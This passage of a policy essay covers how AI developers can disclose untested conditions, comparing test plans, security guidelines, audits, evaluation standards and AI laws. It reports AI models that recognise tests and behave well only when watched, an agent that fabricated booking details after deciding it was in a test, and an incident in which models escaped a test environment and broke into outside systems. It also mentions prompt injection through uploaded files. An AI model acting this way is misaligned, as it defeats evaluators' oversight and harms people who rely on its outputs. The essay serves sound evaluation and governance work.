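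Even an independent sample covers only the conditions it came from, so 300 trials in English without a failure put no limit on the failure rate in Spanish. Kaur shows that this problem affects any test set, because all the failures could occur on inputs that the test rarely or never samples. A developer therefore needs a reason to think that its test inputs resemble real ones. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the test prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The test prompts may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur could not check this.

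The calculation also fails if a model can tell when someone is testing it. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that tests a coding assistant 1,000 times. The company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant has harmful goals, and assumes that a harmful one would insert a security flaw 1% of the time. After 1,000 clean tests, the odds that it is harmful fall below 1 in 20,000. But an assistant that recognised the tests could behave perfectly in all of them and insert flaws later, so the clean results would provide no evidence about its goals.

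Testing works much better, though not perfectly, if the assistant cannot distinguish tests from real use. In one version of the example, a harmful assistant's best strategy is to insert a flaw about once in 1,000 tasks. It would then have a 37% chance of passing all the tests, after which it would insert about ten flaws in 10,000 real tasks. These models are simplified, but agents do sometimes notice that they are being tested. In a flight-booking task in Baek and colleagues' study, the booking site would not open. The agent reasoned that it was in a "demo/test environment", invented the reservation details and started adding the flights to a calendar. Such remarks were rare and appeared in only one of the 12 tasks.

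### The parts of an entry

A reviewer who learns that nobody tested a condition still has to decide what to do about it. An entry can help with that decision if it has seven parts:

- **Condition:** a description precise enough for someone else to test it.
- **Test status:** one of the six statuses, such as "not tested" or "partly tested".
- **Reason:** why the developer has not tested it, which helps a reviewer judge whether the gap will be easy to close.
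- **Possible harm:** who could suffer, and how badly.
- **Indirect evidence:** results from similar conditions or systems, with a note that they are indirect, or the word "none".
- **Restriction:** what the developer has switched off, limited or given to a person until it runs the test.
- **Retest trigger:** the date or event that will prompt a first test or a new one.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, offer a template with several of these parts. They wrote it after surveying 500 model cards and intended it for models that anyone can download and modify. On the line about leaks of a model's standing instructions, the developer must choose "Resistant", "Vulnerable" or "Not tested", which keeps readers from mistaking a missing test for a pass.

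Another section has space for anything "Not evaluated or insufficiently tested", followed by a checklist of "known unknowns". The checklist includes safety in other languages, use with tools, images and audio, and long-term misuse at scale. Developers also use the template to report limits on time and resources. According to a notice for people who modify the model, the results apply only to the released version, and new safety tests are needed after fine-tuning.

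The template doesn't apply its three-way choice consistently. Most lines on resistance to attacks, such as "Resists role-play jailbreaks", have a single box. An empty box could mean that the model failed the test or that nobody ran it. Adding "Vulnerable" and "Not tested" boxes to these lines would fix this. The section on gaps also has no fields for the possible harm or the restriction on use, so a developer would have to add them.

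### A worked list for the refund chatbot

Here is how the shop's list might look with all seven parts. The status and reason share a column.

| Condition | Status and reason | Possible harm | Indirect evidence | Restriction | Retest trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in uploaded files | Not tested. We added uploads after our hostile-input tests. | Thieves obtain refunds of up to $50 each. | The chatbot resisted 300 typed attacks. | A clerk approves refunds in any chat with a file. | Before we remove the clerk's check |
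| Hostile customers writing in Spanish | Not tested. Our attackers spoke only English. | Same as above | Studies of other models often found weaker safeguards outside English. | A clerk approves all refunds requested in Spanish. | By August 1 |
| Two agents on one order | Not tested. Each test customer had a different order. | We refund an order twice. | None | Only the chat agent can issue refunds, and each customer can have one chat open. | Before the email agent can issue refunds |
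| More than five requests a second | Partly tested. Our test account allows five. | Refunds arrive late or twice. | None | Extra customers wait in a queue. | Before the November sales |
| Photographs of damaged goods | Not tested. We have no photographs with known correct decisions. | We refuse honest customers or pay false claims. | None | A clerk decides every claim that includes a photograph. | When we have 300 photographs with known decisions |
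| Ordinary customers asking about internal notes | Partly tested. We tried 40 polite chats, and nobody asked twice. | Customers learn private details or staff suspicions. | A study found such leaks in similar agents. | The chatbot cannot open the notes. | Before we give it access |
| Children using a parent's account | Not tested. We have not found a suitable way to recruit children. | A child shares personal details. | None | None. We do not check ages. | By December 1 |
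| Model recognises our tests | Not tested. Our test orders all have numbers beginning with "TEST". | Our other results look better than they should. | Errors in the clerk's daily sample match our tests. | The clerk continues the daily sample. | At the next full test, with realistic order numbers |
| Fine-tuned copy | Not applicable. We use the provider's model unchanged. | | | | If we train our own copy |

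The row about children shows that the shop has no restriction in place. A regulator might object to that, but the disclosure would let it identify the specific problem.

A developer could cover the same gaps in wording that gives a reviewer almost nothing to use. A weak entry about uploaded files might read:

> The chatbot may be vulnerable to adversarial content in certain file types.

This could describe a failed test, a partial test or a guess. A strong version would be:

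> We have not tested files that contain hidden instructions. Customers could first upload files on May 20, after our hostile-input tests in March. In those tests, the chatbot resisted all 300 attacks that we typed into the chat, but that result does not cover files. A hidden instruction might make the chatbot issue a refund of up to $50, so a clerk will approve every refund in a chat that includes a file until we have tested such files.

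A weak entry about photographs might read:

> Image understanding has not been extensively evaluated, and there are no known issues.

"Not extensively" is compatible with no photographs or with 5,000, and a developer that never looked will have no known issues. A strong version would be:

> We have not tested the chatbot on photographs of damaged goods, because we have none for which we know the correct decision. The chatbot might refuse an honest customer or accept a picture of someone else's broken lamp. We have no indirect evidence either way. A clerk decides every claim that includes a photograph. We are saving those decisions and will test the chatbot when we have 300.

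The strong versions are several times longer, but a buyer can act on them. For example, a buyer without a clerk would know to switch off uploads.

### Could a long list become boilerplate?

Legal scholars who criticise compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices and nutrition labels, argue that readers ignore long notices and that routine warnings crowd out useful ones. Chae and colleagues reply that those notices are written for ordinary consumers, while model cards are written for developers with more technical skill. They still accept that a template shouldn't overwhelm readers with detail.

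Their reply is only partly convincing, because some reviewers have no technical background. A small shop owner choosing a chatbot may read a safety document much as a consumer reads a privacy notice. For such readers, the developer can put the few entries with the most serious potential harm on the first page and the rest in an appendix.

The wording of the list matters as much as its length. A developer can check whether an entry is specific enough by asking if it would also be true of a different product. "May be vulnerable to adversarial content" would be true of almost any product, while the sentence about the clerk and the May 20 uploads would not. Restrictions and retest triggers are particularly hard to copy from another document because they commit the developer to actions that a reviewer can check.

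Chae and colleagues' checklist could turn into boilerplate. Developers of nearly every new model could truthfully tick "Long-term misuse at scale not evaluated", so a reviewer would learn little about any one model from the tick. The boxes work better as reminders to write a full entry. Chae and colleagues leave it to future research to measure whether their proposals, including the template, reduce misuse.

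Shortening the list also has a drawback, because a reviewer can't see which conditions the developer considered and left out. The developer can publish its selection rule, with one line for each condition it dropped. The shop's lines might include "Voice notes: the chatbot does not accept them" and "Phones: they send the same text as laptops." A reviewer who knows that the phone app shortens long messages could then point out that the second line is wrong.

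## How do security and evaluation documents state what they leave out?

Software testers, security engineers, drug companies and auditors described the gaps in their own work long before AI developers published model cards. Their documents differ in whether writers must state a gap, whether they must explain it, and what readers may conclude when a document doesn't mention a subject.

### Software test plans and completion reports

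IEEE 829, a standard for test documents from the engineering association IEEE, has a clause for stating what a test plan leaves out. Coley Consulting's *IEEE 829 Test Plans* lists the 16 clauses that the 1998 version sets out for a test plan. The fourth is "Features to be Tested". The fifth, "Features not to be Tested", asks for the parts of the software's specification that the team excludes and the reasons for excluding them. It applies to significant combinations of features as well as single ones.

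A specification lists what the software should do, and every feature in it belongs under one of the two clauses. If a specification has 40 features and the plan names 31 to test and seven to leave out, a reviewer can see that two are missing and ask about them.

A team writes its plan before testing, so the plan can't show which tests the team later dropped. Under the successor standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-3, *Software and systems engineering* (2021), the team records those changes in a test completion report. Its headings include deviations from planned testing, factors that blocked progress, and residual risks. Suppose the refund chatbot's team planned to upload 300 files with hidden instructions but had tried only 120 by the release date. The 180 untried files are a deviation, the release date is the factor that blocked progress, and the chance that a thief gets a refund through an untested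 kind of file is a residual risk.

A reviewer can't assume that every team uses all these headings, because the standard allows "tailored" conformance, in which an organisation adapts the documents to its own needs. Deviations also depend on the plan, so a team that never planned to test Spanish has not deviated by leaving it out.

### Attacks that an internet protocol does not address

*Security Considerations Guidelines* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) sets out the security information required in documents that define internet protocols, the rules by which computers exchange data. A protocol doesn't have to withstand every attack, but its document must describe "which attacks are out of scope (and why!)" and divide the remaining attacks into those the protocol protects against and those that can succeed.

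The guidelines require authors to consider at least eavesdropping, replayed messages, attackers who insert, delete or change messages, and attackers who secretly sit between the two sides. Authors must also identify possible denial-of-service attacks, which make a system unavailable. The list is the same for every protocol, so a reviewer can notice when one of these attacks is missing.

Rescorla and Korver also require authors to consider use across the whole internet, without assuming that a firewall protects the system, or to explain why such use is out of scope. Their reasons are that protocols designed for closed networks often end up on the open internet, a network that looks isolated may not be, and a firewall doesn't stop insiders. Authors who rely on another security protocol running underneath theirs must specify which protections they expect from it. By that standard, "our model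 provider handles safety" would be an inadequate entry for the refund chatbot.

Rescorla and Korver demonstrate the guidelines on SMTP, the protocol that carries email between servers. The original SMTP document had no section on security, because nobody required one. A later version had a detailed section, but they still found subjects to add, including junk email and the lack of protection against someone reading messages in transit.

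One rule in that later version requires something close to a "not tested" status. Other computers can ask a mail server whether an address exists, but some sites turn this check off for security reasons. Their servers must then answer with code 252, which can't be confused with the reply for a confirmed or rejected address. A server breaks the rule if it returns 250 (success) after checking only the address's format, or if it returns 550 (failure) for every request.

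### Scope, assumptions and unknown components

In a *penetration test*, a company hires specialists to try to break into its systems. Their report normally lists the systems they attacked, the dates, and anything the company put off limits. Suppose a shop gives the testers five days and forbids attacks on its payment system, which belongs to another firm. A clean report then means that these testers found no way in within five days without touching the payment system, though a thief would not be bound by either limit.

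The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smart cards, states many limits as assumptions. A manufacturer might assume that administrators are honest and competent, or that a device stands in a locked room. The evaluators accept these assumptions without testing them. They also examine the product in a particular configuration, so a buyer who switches on an extra feature may be using a configuration that nobody evaluated.

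An assumption can therefore contain an untested condition that is easy to overlook. "We assume that customers upload no files" sounds like a fact about customers, but it also means the evaluators did not examine what happens when a customer uploads a file.

A *software bill of materials* lists the components in a program, including the components inside other components. Authors can't always trace every branch. The US government's minimum elements for these lists, published in 2021, require authors to identify these gaps, called "known unknowns", so that a reader can distinguish a component that contains nothing else from one whose contents the author doesn't know. Under the same rules, the reader should assume that a branch is incomplete unless the author states that it is complete.

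### Missing information in medicine and auditing

In the European Union, a company applying to sell a new medicine submits a risk management plan. The plan lists known and suspected risks, and has a separate category called "missing information" for gaps in knowledge that could matter to patients, such as the effects of long-term use. A group left out of the trials belongs in this category only if the company has a scientific reason to think the medicine's safety might differ in that group.

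The rule behind the refund chatbot's list instead requires a developer to have a reason for leaving a condition out, which suits AI better. Medical researchers know a lot about how pregnancy or kidney disease changes a drug's effect, but nobody knows as much about how a change of language affects a model's refusals.

Auditors must decide whether a gap in the evidence changes their conclusion. Suppose a company won't let its auditor count the stock in one warehouse. If the possible error is significant but confined to the stock, the auditor gives a *qualified opinion*, meaning the accounts are fair except for the possible effects of that gap. If the error could affect the accounts as a whole, the auditor gives no opinion. In both cases the auditor must explain what evidence was missing. An auditor may give an opinion without any qualification only after obtaining enough evidence, so readers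 can learn from that kind of opinion too.

AI evaluators have met similar restrictions. In July and August 2026, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which internal models escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the proposal *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The proposal recommends that companies give evaluators their reasons for refusing access. Evaluators could then report those reasons and, as an auditor would, state whether the missing evidence might change their conclusion.

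### STREAM's 28 criteria

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting on benchmarks that measure whether an AI model has knowledge or skills that could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. The standard has 28 criteria, refined with feedback from 23 experts. A report gets one point for each criterion it fully satisfies, half a point where it gives only the minimum, and none otherwise. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three published reports with these criteria.

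None of the 28 criteria calls for a general list of untested conditions, but several call for details of what the developer skipped or changed within a test.

| Part of the test | What the report must contain if the developer skipped or changed it |
|---|---|
| Other test conditions, such as different safeguards or tools | A statement that the developer did not try any, with an explanation for full credit |
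| Attempts to get around the model's safeguards | A statement that the developer made none, with a reason for full credit |
| Checking the automatic grader against people or another grader | A statement that nobody checked it, with an explanation for full credit |
| Comparison with human performance | A reason why the comparison was not feasible or useful, with supporting details for full credit |
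| Use of the whole question set | The number of questions used and, for full credit, the size of the full set and how the developer chose from it |
| Testing the released version of the model | A description of the version tested and, for full credit, an estimate of how its capabilities differ from the released version's |

This scoring gives developers credit for admitting what they left out. A developer that writes "We did not check the automatic grader, because we could not hire a microbiologist in time" gets the full point for that criterion, while one that doesn't mention the check gets nothing. In discussing human comparisons, McCaslin and colleagues explain that unless a developer gives a reason, outsiders can't tell whether it made a careful decision or designed the test badly.

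The standard also lets a developer leave out hazardous details without losing points if it confirms that it gave them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute. That body then provides a statement about them. Readers can't see the details, but they know that the details exist and that someone outside the company has examined them.

No criterion mentions languages, load, concurrency or model drift. The closest to drift is a criterion that calls for a forecast of how performance might improve in the three to six months after release as people find better ways to use the model. Leaving out load makes sense for this kind of test, because server load is unlikely to affect how much biology a model knows. It is harder to defend leaving out languages, because a model's safeguards may work less well outside English. A developer could report other languages under "other test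 conditions", but could also earn that point by varying only the tools.

A more basic limitation is that reviewers apply most of the criteria separately to each test in the report, so a report loses no points on them for a test that was never run. Readers can find some of these gaps with the reporting template, in which the developer lists the threats it considers relevant and then links each test to some of them. If no test is linked to a threat, the developer has reported no benchmark for it.

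STREAM does not fully cover studies that measure how much AI assistance improves people's performance on a task. McCaslin and colleagues offer preliminary advice for these studies, including a recommendation that evaluators state each study's limits. For example, a study lasting a few days may not show what beginners could learn over several months, and a harmless substitute may not perfectly represent the dangerous material it replaces.

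### Audit Cards and Evaluation Cards

STREAM covers the details of one kind of test. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for reporting the circumstances of any AI evaluation. The checklist includes who the evaluators were, what they examined and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and whether anyone reviewed their work. Evaluators should give their justifications, assumptions and limitations throughout.

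Under the checklist, a report should also state its *obsolescence criteria*, the changes that would make a result out of date, such as substantial fine-tuning, a new component or a different use. Staufer and colleagues examined 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, written by developers and outside evaluators, and found none that stated such criteria. Eighteen acknowledged limitations, but typically in general terms that did not relate to particular choices of method. Only seven described the evaluators' access or resources, so readers of the other 13 could not tell how much these had restricted the work.

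Like STREAM, this scoring gives full credit for an honest admission. For example, a report gets the top score for review if it states that nobody reviewed it and justifies this. The scale has only three levels, so it can't separate a good account of limitations from an excellent one. It also measures how fully a report describes an evaluation, not the quality of the evaluation.

Staufer and colleagues accept that fuller reports take time, which evaluators often lack. One expert they interviewed said time pressure was one reason many reports omit details about the evaluators. Time pressure is a weaker reason for leaving out untested behaviours, because writing "we did not test Spanish" takes seconds, although deciding which of many missing tests to list takes longer.

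Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, try to save evaluators this work. Their software collects already published results and puts them into a common format. In June 2026 it covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. No field is compulsory, but the system shows which are empty. For the median benchmark, only 10.7% of the documentation was complete.

The system also shows exactly what a score covers. For example, a reader can trace GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" to a particular part of the MATH-500 benchmark. This makes gaps easier to find, because a benchmark has a fixed number of parts and a reader can see which have no score.

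An empty field doesn't show why the information is missing. Reuel and colleagues also left out decisions that aren't normally published, such as whether to run a pilot, because having to fill in extra forms has discouraged evaluators from using earlier tools. A decision not to test Yoruba usually isn't published either, so the system would have nothing to flag. One field, which records whether a model or benchmark is still maintained, does depend on voluntary disclosure. The website hides this field if nobody fills it in, so readers may not realise that the information is missing.

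*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends that evaluators describe the languages in their test data, when they created the data, and whether any answers depend on time or region. It also recommends that they explain where their results may not generalise and, if they must keep test questions secret, describe how they made and checked them. A report that followed this advice would let readers work out which languages were missing, even if it did not list them.

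### How long a safety case stays valid

A gap in a safety case can undermine its conclusion. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* calls an unresolved doubt of this kind a "defeater". A developer should resolve each defeater, or assess the remaining risk and explain why it is acceptable. The reviewers consider a case incomplete until the developer has done this, so readers should not be reassured when a case doesn't mention a doubt.

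Some of the gaps they found concern the conditions of use. DeepMind's main claim referred to a model in "deployment Y", but the case did not specify the tasks, how many copies would run at once, or the scale of use. It described the deployment as internal, which could have meant the research division alone or all of Google, a company with about 185,000 employees and services used around the world.

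DeepMind expected the case to cover "immediate successors" to the model within four months. The reviewers objected that no measurable condition supported this period. The case depended on the model being poor at acting secretly and at understanding its own situation. But both abilities draw on skills that also make a product more useful, such as planning and understanding what other people believe. DeepMind would therefore be working to improve some of these skills during the four months. A fixed period is a weak guarantee because that progress could invalidate the case before the period ends.

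The reviewers advise developers to publish three things with a safety case:

- **Triggers for a new review**, such as a model update, a jump in capability, wider use or news of a new threat.
- **A monitoring process** that collects near misses and changes in test results, and uses them to update the assessment of risk.
- **Measurable limits** on the model version, the deployment and the level of capability to which the case applies.

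Tests for secretive behaviour can also stop being valid without any visible change, because a model that became good enough at hiding its behaviour would pass them.

The reviewers also doubt that testing alone could support such a strong claim. They write that engineers typically have to demonstrate failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm. Showing this through testing would take about three billion independent trials, by the 3/*n* rule for tests without failures.

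These are the standards for deciding whether to release a system. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used its case for such a decision or had meant it as exploratory research. Some of their demands would be excessive for a research paper, but the reviewers would have known which standard to apply if DeepMind had stated the document's purpose.

Security and evaluation documents acknowledge that developers must keep some evidence private. A developer who withholds evidence should state that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers.

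### The documents compared

| Document | Must the writer state gaps? | Must the writer give a reason? | What may a reader infer from silence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 829 test plan | Yes, for features in the specification | Yes | The team overlooked a feature if neither list includes it. |
| 29119-3 completion report | It has headings for deviations and residual risks. | It has a heading for factors that blocked progress. | Little about conditions that were never in the plan |
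| Security section of an internet protocol | Yes, for attacks out of scope | Yes | The authors broke the rules if the attack is on the minimum list. |
| Penetration test report | Usually, through its scope and dates | It varies. | Nobody attacked systems outside the scope. |
| Common Criteria documents | Partly, through assumptions and the configuration | No | Nobody evaluated other configurations. |
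| Software bill of materials | Yes, for unknown components | No | The list is incomplete unless the author states otherwise. |
| EU drug risk management plan | Yes, if the gap could matter to patients | Yes | The company saw no important gap, or missed it. |
| Auditor's opinion | Yes, if the gap is significant | Yes | The auditor had enough evidence. |
| STREAM report | Only for certain steps within a test | Yes, for full credit on most of them | The report loses points, but the developer may still have done the step. |
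| Audit Card | Yes, as limitations | Yes | The report loses points. |
| Evaluation Card | No | No | The published sources lacked the information, or the software did not look for it. |
| Safety case, as the DeepMind reviewers would have it | Yes | Yes | The case is incomplete. |

The strongest entries in the last column come from fields where someone can enforce the rules. An auditor who hides a restriction may lose the right to practise, and the body that approves internet standards can refuse a protocol. STREAM, Audit Cards and Evaluation Cards are research proposals with no such means of enforcement. Legal duties may change what a reader can infer, at least for the developers they cover.

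### What AI documents could borrow

AI developers could adopt a minimum list like the one for internet protocols. The five familiar conditions, from hostile input to drift, would be a reasonable start. A developer could still leave out any of them, but would have to state and justify the exclusion.

AI safety documents could adopt the rule that software bills of materials use for missing information, so that readers treat a condition as untested unless the document reports a test. A developer with a good result would then have a reason to publish it. The rule would not expose a developer that ran a test, saw the system fail and kept quiet, because readers could not tell a hidden failure from a test that was never run.

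Developers could also copy the auditor's habit of connecting each gap to the conclusion, and add the conditions under which the conclusion lapses. For the refund chatbot, the result might read:

> We conclude that the chatbot can safely issue refunds of up to $50 to customers who write in English. This conclusion does not cover our busiest hours, which we could not test because our provider limits test traffic. If the chatbot fails under load, we might pay some refunds twice, so a clerk will approve all refunds during the November sales. The conclusion lapses on January 31, or earlier if we change the model, the instructions or the $50 limit.

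A reviewer who disagreed could challenge a particular part, for instance by asking whether a clerk could keep up during the sales.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Under the IEEE 829 method, the team starts with the specification, removes the features it will test, and lists the rest. The refund chatbot has a specification for its refund policy, but not for what customters might write. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10³⁰⁰ possible messages of 100 words, almost all of them gibberish that nobody needs to test. Nobody has a complete list of the *kinds* of meaningful message, so the developer can't find the untested kinds by removing the tested ones from a list.

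Security engineers have a similar problem, because attackers don't follow a specification. Rescorla and Korver ask authors to cover known or foreseeable risks, and they don't claim that their minimum list is complete. Their additions to the email document also show that outside readers can find gaps the original authors missed. An AI developer could likewise ask people who didn't plan the tests to look for gaps in its list of untested conditions before release.

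A company can disable an untested button in ordinary software, but a language model has no setting that turns off its Spanish. A shop could instruct its chatbot to answer only in English, or filter out other languages, but it would then have to test whether the instruction or filter works.

A developer can instead describe exactly what it tested, including the versions, languages and loads, and state that everything else is untested. It can then list the most serious gaps as separate entries.

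## What do laws and official guidance require?

The main AI laws require developers to report test results, and some also require them to disclose known limitations. None of the laws discussed below imposes a general duty to list untested conditions.

| Text | Whom it covers | When it applies | Test results | Known limitations | Untested conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 and Annex IV | Providers of high-risk systems | From December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 | Yes | Yes | Only as "foreseeable" problems |
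| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Developers of the most advanced models who sign it | Since August 2, 2025 | Yes | Yes, for safeguards | Partly, as assumptions and differences from real use |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier (most advanced) models | Since January 1, 2026 | Summaries, from large developers | No separate item | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | From January 1, 2027 | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California |

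### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act puts its heaviest documentation duties on *high-risk* systems, such as programs that rank job applicants. The refund chatbot probably wouldn't count as one. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties in July 2026, partly because technical standards were late. They will start on December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I. Systems on the market before the duties start are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

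Suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applications and has tested it only on applications in German. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the company to give employers instructions that state the levels of accuracy and robustness for which it has "tested and validated" the program. The instructions must also describe "any known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect those levels and, under a separate clause, any "known or foreseeable circumstance" that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

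The change from "and" to "or" could matter for untested conditions. The company can foresee that some applicants will write in Polish, but nobody knows how well the program ranks them. The company might argue that an unknown effect falls outside the first clause. That argument is weaker under the second clause, where a foreseeable risk is enough, and unfair rankings could affect applicants' right to equal treatment.

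Even so, the company could comply with a vague warning such as "accuracy may be lower in other languages". A regulator might object that this doesn't meet another Article 13 requirement, that instructions be "concise, complete, correct and clear". The company could answer that a list of every untested language would not be concise. It would avoid the argument by writing "We tested 4,000 applications in German and none in any other language."

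Regulators and certification bodies will see more than employers do. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires technical documentation that includes the testing procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, and "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". A company that left out a failed test would break this rule. The annex does not require the company to list tests it never ran, but an official could compare the languages in the test data with those that applicants use. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form for the documentation.

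The July 2026 amendments also apply when someone else turns a company's AI system into a high-risk one. The original company must tell the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes", unless it has clearly specified that nobody should make this change. This duty covers only what the company knows, so it doesn't extend to conditions the company never tried, and it could discourage testing.

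The amendments allow fines for companies that give "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" when the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body, asks about systems it supervises. A company that had never tested its system in Polish might comply with Article 13 even if it left this out of its instructions, but it would risk a fine if it gave the AI Office an evasive answer.

Article 15 sets the standard of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the documents must describe. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 15*, systems must perform consistently "throughout their lifecycle" and be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those arising from interaction with people or other systems. Where appropriate, companies must also guard against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

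The article sets no test for robustness and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025), a legal analysis, identifies shortcomings in these provisions.

### The Model Report for the most advanced models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. These rules took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice or by other means. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators presume developers who follow the code comply with the Act, which is a strong reason to sign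 it.

The code's safety and security chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The drafters say in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they assumed these rules would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

A developer who signs must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a model, apart from a short extension that the office may allow. Several items required by the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) bear on gaps in testing:

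- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- "uncertainties and assumptions" about how people would use the model and build it into other systems
- the limitations of the safeguards
- the access and resources that the evaluators had
- the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which the developer's justification for accepting the risks would no longer hold

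The last item resembles what the outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case asked for. If one of those conditions occurs, the developer must update the report. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed. Each update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed. If a planned change to a model calls for an update, the developer must finish the update before releasing the change.

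The chapter comes closest to covering untested conditions in its definition of "external validity", the quality that lets evaluators use a test result to predict behaviour outside the test. Developers can demonstrate it by documenting the test environment and "the ways in which it diverges from the real-world context". A developer who tested a model in English, with one user at a time, would have at least two differences to record. But the chapter gives this documentation only as an example, so a developer could demonstrate external validity another way without mentioning languages.

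The code has stricter rules for other kinds of missing information. A developer that reports a serious incident without some of the required facts must record in the report that it doesn't have them. A developer that can't find a qualified outside evaluator must explain this and take the "additional uncertainty" into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, much as an auditor links a gap in the evidence to the conclusion. The code has no such rule for a test that the developer chose not to run.

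A buyer may never see the report that a developer gives the AI Office. The office gets it without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The developer has to publish only a summary, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It may remove sensitive commercial information from that summary.

### Could silence be misleading under California law?

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report before releasing a new model. Glassman explains in *California's SB 53* that the report lists the model's release date, intended uses, supported languages and conditions of use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. A system card can serve as the report. Going further is "encouraged, but not required", according to the statute's text on Counsel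 Stack. A developer could therefore list 40 supported languages, test its safeguards only in English, and still satisfy this part of the law.

The law's rule on false statements is more likely to cause such a developer trouble. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, a developer must not make "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers must also not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own published safety framework, the document that describes how they handle catastrophic risk. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, lawmakers exempted statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

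Simply leaving out an untested condition probably doesn't break the rule, because the rule covers statements. An omission could, however, make a statement misleading. Suppose a developer with 40 supported languages writes:

> Our safeguards prevent the model from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

If the developer tested those safeguards only in English, a regulator could argue that readers would take the sentence to cover all 40 languages. The developer might reply that it reasonably expected the English results to hold in the others. The studies that found weaker safeguards in other languages make that reply less convincing. A narrower sentence, such as "Our safeguards blocked 98% of the harmful requests we tried in English", would be much safer, even if the developer mentioned no other language. This is an interpretation of the wording, and a court might disagree.

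The rule also covers only very serious harm. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* gives the threshold as a single incident that contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. The refund chatbot's errors in Spanish would fall far below this threshold, even if it paid out wrongly for years.

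A developer could also break the law by breaking a commitment in its own safety framework. If the framework committed the developer to test every supported language, skipping one would be a violation. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

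An assessment of 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria found a median score of 18%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, which makes it difficult to prove that a company has broken a promise. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may test more than its framework promises.

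The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to smaller developers too, but the penalty clause in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025) names only large developers.

### New York and the federal government

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 barred knowingly misleading omissions as well as misleading statements. That wording would have worked better for untested conditions than the wording of California's SB 53, because a regulator would not have had to identify a statement that the omission made misleading. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. Where the amended text follows SB 53, the same argument about half-true statements applies.

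A federal executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models before release. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether developers must report gaps in their testing.

In January 2026, NIST released for comment a draft of voluntary guidance, AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that software runs and grades. The draft advises evaluators to define what they want to measure, report statistical uncertainty, share details of the evaluation, and qualify their claims. An evaluator who followed this advice would write "the model refused 98% of the English requests in this set" instead of "the model refuses harmful requests". Readers would then know the scope of the result, but they would still have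 to work out which conditions had not been tested.

### Proposals on internal use and outside audits

Developers also use their most capable models internally, for example to write code and train later models. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The EU code requires a description of how the developer has used the model. Neither specifies what to disclose about these deployments, according to Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

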